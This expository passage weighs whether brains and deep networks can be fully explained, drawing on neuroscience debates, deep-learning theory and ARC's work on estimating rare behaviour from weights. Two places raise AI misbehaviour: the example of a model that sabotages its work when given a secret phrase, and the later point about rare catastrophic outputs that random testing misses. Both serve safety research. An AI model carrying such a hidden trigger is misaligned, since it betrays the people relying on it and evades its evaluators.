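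### Whether a complete account exists

The formula gives a finite answer only if an explanation exists that people could eventually understand. Some neuroscientists now doubt that one exists for complex behaviour. Bence Ölveczky of Harvard University, whose laboratory ran the songbird and lever-pressing experiments, describes his change of mind in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026). Early in his career, when he studied how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing, he could follow signals from one group of neurons to the next and see a complex computation break down into simple steps. This approach stopped working when he moved on to the cortex. He writes that scientists have been unable to explain many complex behaviours this way, and that they may need a new idea of what "understanding" means.

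Nicole Rust, another neuroscientist, argues in *Neuroscience needs a new paradigm* that nobody can understand a part of the brain by studying it alone, because the parts affect one another through feedback loops, as they do in the weather or a megacity. Her argument applies less well to a language model, where signals travel only forwards from layer to layer within a single pass. Feedback arises when the model takes its own earlier output as input, so the argument is weak for the choice of one word and much stronger for an agent that works for hours.

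Other researchers are more hopeful about explaining the brain. In The Transmitter's *Reverse engineering neural circuits*, the neuroscientist Tim Behrens and the article's author suspect that specialised circuits with orderly wiring, the kind researchers have managed to explain, make up much more of the brain than people think.

The most confident prediction about AI comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They point out that researchers know everything that goes into a network: its architecture, its training data, its objective and its learning rule. In the simplest version of that rule, each step of training changes a weight w to

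w − η × (slope of the loss at w),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In simple cases, mathematicians can solve the whole training process in advance. Suppose a network has one weight, its loss is (w − 3)², w starts at 5, and η is 0.1. The slope is 2(w − 3), so every step reduces the distance from 3 by a fifth. After t steps, w = 3 + 2 × 0.8ᵗ. Anyone can calculate that w will be about 3.2 after ten steps without performing any of them.

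Real networks have billions of weights that affect one another. Simon and colleagues accept that this complexity is the main obstacle, but argue that it hides simple regularities, such as the laws that relate a model's loss to its size and training compute. However, *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the finding that some processes with simple laws are provably irreducible, so knowing the laws does not guarantee a shortcut to predicting the outcome. One example is Rule 110, which determines the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A row that follows this rule can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut can predict what it will do.

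Simon and colleagues disagree with Ölveczky less than their titles suggest, because they are discussing different things. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that is mostly about training and averages. They write that it "will not and should not aim to describe everything", and they compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. Just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule, a theory could predict a model's average error to three decimal places without revealing that the model sabotages its work when given a secret phrase. Ölveczky asks whether people can follow how a particular system produces a particular complex behaviour, and the theory could succeed completely without answering that question.

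Human limits may matter as much as missing knowledge. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, Yarkoni (2018) calculates that knowledge growing at 3.5% a year increases a thousandfold in 200 years, a rate he finds plausible for neuroscience. He suggests that if future neuroscientists still can't claim to understand the brain, a lack of knowledge may not be the reason. They would have a thousand times more to learn, with the same human memory. In AI, knowledge could accumulate far faster.

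The Alignment Research Center is trying to get around this limit by having an algorithm use the explanation, so that no person has to understand all of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes algorithms that estimate how a network will behave directly from its weights, without running it on examples. For example, suppose a neuron doubles its input and sets negative results to zero, and its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula gives its average output as 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. Estimating that average by running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.12, and getting the typical error down to 1% would take more than 20,000 inputs.

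The advantage would be greatest for rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of including such an input. An algorithm that worked from the weights could in principle estimate the risk without finding one. The center has an algorithm that beats random sampling for simple networks, on average over random weights and with inputs drawn from a bell curve. It does not yet have versions for trained language models and the text that people give them.
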